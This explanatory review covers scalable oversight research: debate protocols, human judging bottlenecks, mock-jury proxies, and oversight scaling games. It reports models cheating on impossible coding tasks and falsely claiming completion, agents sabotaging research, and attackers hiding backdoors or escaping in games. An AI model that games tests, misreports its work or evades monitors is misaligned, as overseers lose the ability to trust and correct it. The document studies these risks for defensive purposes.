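Changing the protocol might reduce the damage. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge. A stronger version would let an opponent overrule the judge on a small, fixed share of questions, so a claim could win only if its argument held up despite some wrong verdicts. But a dishonest opponent could overrule exactly the verdicts that a true claim depended on.

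The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm the errors can do. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. An AI agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 1% makes 100 errors. If 20 well-chosen actions could sabotage a research project, 99% accuracy would not be enough. The same accuracy might be fine if the company could correct the agent before it had made 20 errors.

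### Questions on which experts disagree

Experimenters usually choose questions with an agreed answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the most important oversight involves questions without one. The paper considers plans to have AI agents do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. This research would have to produce an estimate of how likely the next model is to secretly pursue its own goals.

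Much of that work consists of what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, researchers may have run an experiment on a model they deliberately made deceptive. Someone then has to decide how much the result reveals about a more capable model, and experts may disagree even after reading the same evidence.

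Debate and similar protocols divide a hard question into easier ones, but some of those may still be matters of judgment, and the answers are hard to recombine. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰) if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 20% if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. A judge who evaluated every paper correctly but mistakenly treated their errors as independent could therefore be far too confident in the conclusion.

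Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find than human researchers', partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers would not think to look for.

This argument is mainly theoretical, but current models do misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests that gave models impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These tests show that models can produce misleading work, but not that human reviewers would miss it, since many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

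Bowkis and colleagues suggest two proxies with known answers. One is a task that experts can judge easily but non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching. This reproduces a lack of expertise, but not disagreement among experts. The other is a completed research project whose results came out after the model's training cutoff. Judges would see only what researchers knew partway through, when experts might still have disagreed. Experimenters could then score the judges' answers against what the project eventually found. This is closer to the real problem, but it works only for disputes that have since been settled.

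Experiments with answer keys therefore probably overstate how well oversight will work on open questions. Nobody can say by how much, because there is no agreed way to score a judge on an open question.

### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

In the 2026 paper *AI alignment is a human problem*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their colleagues (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al.) argue that these issues are important because human judgment enters at every stage, from choosing training data and comparing answers to auditing finished systems and supervising them at work. Yet researchers have studied these judgments surprisingly little. The paper names five bottlenecks. People's judgments are biased and depend on context, their values differ and conflict, and their limited attention restricts how much they can review. They are also limited in counterfactual reasoning (working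 out what would have happened if something had been different), and they can't reliably verify work that exceeds their expertise.

Oversight experiments have mostly studied the effects of limited knowledge, usually by asking people to judge claims they don't know enough to check. Some have also studied bias, as in Liu and colleagues' test of rhetoric. Context can affect a judgment even without persuasive language. For example, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes that adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer. An experiment that always offers two answers can't detect this effect.

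The other three bottlenecks are harder to study with short quizzes. Limited attention matters most over long shifts with few errors. Experimenters exclude contested values when they choose only questions with one right answer. An overseer may need counterfactual reasoning to decide whether a project would have succeeded without an AI agent's change to the code, but a judge rarely needs it to choose between two answers about a story.

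The argument supports studying people more carefully but doesn't show that better human judgment would be enough. Bowkis and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, think selecting and training judges and improving their tools would help but probably wouldn't solve the problem alone.

### What mock juries reveal about proxies

Psychologists who study juries have worried for decades about using stand-ins for real jurors. As Bornstein explains in a law article, researchers usually can't assign real judges and juries to experimental conditions or watch them decide, so they simulate trials with volunteers. Many of these volunteers are students, who seldom serve on real juries.

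*The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (Bornstein, 1999) reviewed 26 studies that compared students with other adults and found a difference in verdicts in only five. Where the groups differed, students were usually more lenient toward people accused of crimes. Only two of the 26 studies found that a feature of the trial, such as how a witness had identified a suspect, affected the two groups differently.

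The second finding is more relevant to oversight experiments because it suggests that changes to a procedure usually affect students and other adults in the same way. This modestly supports using convenient participants to compare protocols.

But small studies can miss real differences, and one experiment in the review had only 10 to 14 people in each condition. The review also compared students with other volunteers, not with people deciding real cases, and Bornstein treated the lack of real consequences as a separate problem. Most importantly, the studies measured whether two groups reached similar verdicts, not whether those verdicts were right. Two groups of judges in an oversight experiment could agree closely because the same false argument had persuaded both.

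A later comparison found larger differences. McCabe and Krauss gave 138 students and 240 people from a representative sample a mock hearing on whether to confine a sexually violent offender. The representative sample was more punitive and more persuaded by clinical experts' testimony. Students scored higher on a measure of how much people engage in effortful thinking.

The difference in how judges respond to experts matters for oversight, where judges also hear confident claims from a source that knows more than they do. If the difference carries over, student judges would make a protocol look safer than it would be with ordinary raters. However, the evidence comes from one type of hearing, and being persuaded by an expert is a mistake only if the expert is wrong.

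Professional experience may not remove a bias either. Bornstein describes a study by Landsman and Rakos in which 88 judges and 104 volunteers from a jury pool read the same summary of a lawsuit over a faulty product. The two groups reached similar verdicts, and potentially biasing material affected them similarly. An AI company should therefore test whether its specialists resist misleading arguments. But a study based on a written summary of one lawsuit is weak evidence about specialists who use technical knowledge to check an AI system's work.

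### Extrapolating from a small gap in ability

A protocol may carry over to other people but fail when the model becomes more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using games in which one language model tries to deceive or escape and another tries to stop it. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They gave each model separate ratings for attacking and overseeing in each game.

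The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

The overseer wins half the time if its game rating equals the attacker's, and once in 11 games if the attacker's rating is 400 points higher.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the attacker's general rating were 400 points higher. They allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and the stronger model then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The estimates assume the best number of steps for each game.

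| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's apparent lead is misleading, because a judge who guesses in a single debate is right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap grows, but in debate it levels off near 50%.

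An invented example shows why good results at small capability gaps can mislead. Suppose a game favors the overseer by 400 points when the two models are equally capable, and the overseer loses one point of this advantage for every point by which the attacker is more capable. The overseer wins 91% of the time with no gap and 76% with a gap of 200. A researcher who drew a straight line through these results would predict 61% at a gap of 400 and 31% at 800, but the formula gives 50% and 9%.

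Taking smaller steps can help, which somewhat supports Cotra's hope that methods will keep working just beyond human ability. If four steps of 200 points replace the single 800-point step, each succeeds 76% of the time, and the chance that all four succeed is 33% (0.76⁴). But using too many steps lowers the overall chance of success, because each step can fail. Eight steps of 100 points all succeed only 27% of the time. These figures assume that failures at different steps are independent and that each model remains trustworthy when it becomes the next overseer.

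The pattern also depends on the task, so a trend from one task is a poor guide to another. In one set of debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters had no clear advantage. In a task where an attacker hid faults in code and an overseer looked for them, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote faults that worked, not because they hid them better.

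Engels and colleagues used only model judges, simple games, and attackers that were told to deceive but not trained to defeat these particular overseers, so their percentages are not reliable forecasts for human oversight. The study better supports the need to test several capability gaps between overseer and attacker and report how quickly success falls as the gap widens. Some gaps may be too wide to bridge; in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, for example, Carlsmith doubts that these techniques could help average Mechanical Turk workers evaluate new research in string theory.

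### Five tests of transfer

How much a study needs to resemble real oversight depends on its purpose. *Jury Simulation Goals* (2014) recommends that researchers focus on clean comparisons if they want to develop a theory, and on realism if they want to describe real juries or persuade policymakers. Likewise, a study of why quotations help judges doesn't need working overseers, but a company that relies on a protocol for safety should test it with the people who will use it.

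The table lists five tests, from weakest to strongest, with the closest examples from the experiments described earlier.

| Test | With human judges | With model judges |
|---|---|---|
| A second pool of judges | Partly. Rahman and colleagues compared two belief groups from one platform. | Yes. Several studies compared different judge models. |
| Several levels of judge skill | No planned comparison in the main debate studies. | Yes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used judges from weak to strong. |
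| A stronger model | Partly. Khan and colleagues tried successive versions of their debaters. | Yes. Engels and colleagues varied the ability of both sides. |
| Debaters trained against the judges | Partly. Wen and colleagues tested evaluators on trained models, but without debate. | Yes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model and its critic on a judge's verdicts. |
| A trial with working overseers | Partly. McAleese and colleagues used OpenAI's contractors, but on a special task with many planted bugs. | Partly. Training with a model judge is close to real use, but usually on questions with known answers. |

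Using a second pool of judges shows whether the result depends on one group's habits. With little extra effort, researchers could test stability at the same time by changing a few words in a debate without changing its meaning, then checking whether the verdicts change. UK AISI knew of no earlier experiments with people on this question, although several proposed protocols depend on small changes having small effects.

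Testing judges at several skill levels can show how a protocol's benefit changes with their ability. Repeating the test with a stronger model shows whether the same judges can keep up as the AI improves. Researchers should write down their predictions before running either test, because a trend drawn afterward can be made to fit almost any result.

None of these three tests includes a model that has learned the judges' weaknesses. Researchers could add one by training debaters on verdicts from one group of people, then having a new group from the same pool judge debates from before, during and after training. If accuracy falls for both groups, the debaters have probably found a weakness that people in the pool share. If it falls only for the original group, rotating the judges might help.

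This test is expensive even if a model that imitates the judges supplies most of the verdicts, because people still have to check the model. A new protocol also needs a trial with human judges before anyone can interpret the results of training. In its agenda, UK AISI lists prover-estimator debate, the protocol behind Buhl and colleagues' safety case, as not yet tested in experiments and asks for human trials.

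In a trial with working overseers, employees would use the protocol in their normal jobs, with their usual tools, deadlines and workload. Here AI companies have an advantage over jury researchers, because they can randomly assign their own overseers to different protocols. They can plant errors in the work and compare how many each group catches.

The main difficulty is that planted errors must be much more frequent than real ones. If 100 overseers each review 200 items a day for 20 working days, they see 400,000 items. Planting one error in every 10,000 items gives only 40 errors, too few for a useful comparison. Planting one in every 100 gives 4,000, but the overseers may become more alert because they keep finding errors. A company could use two or three different rates and measure how much detection falls as errors become rarer.
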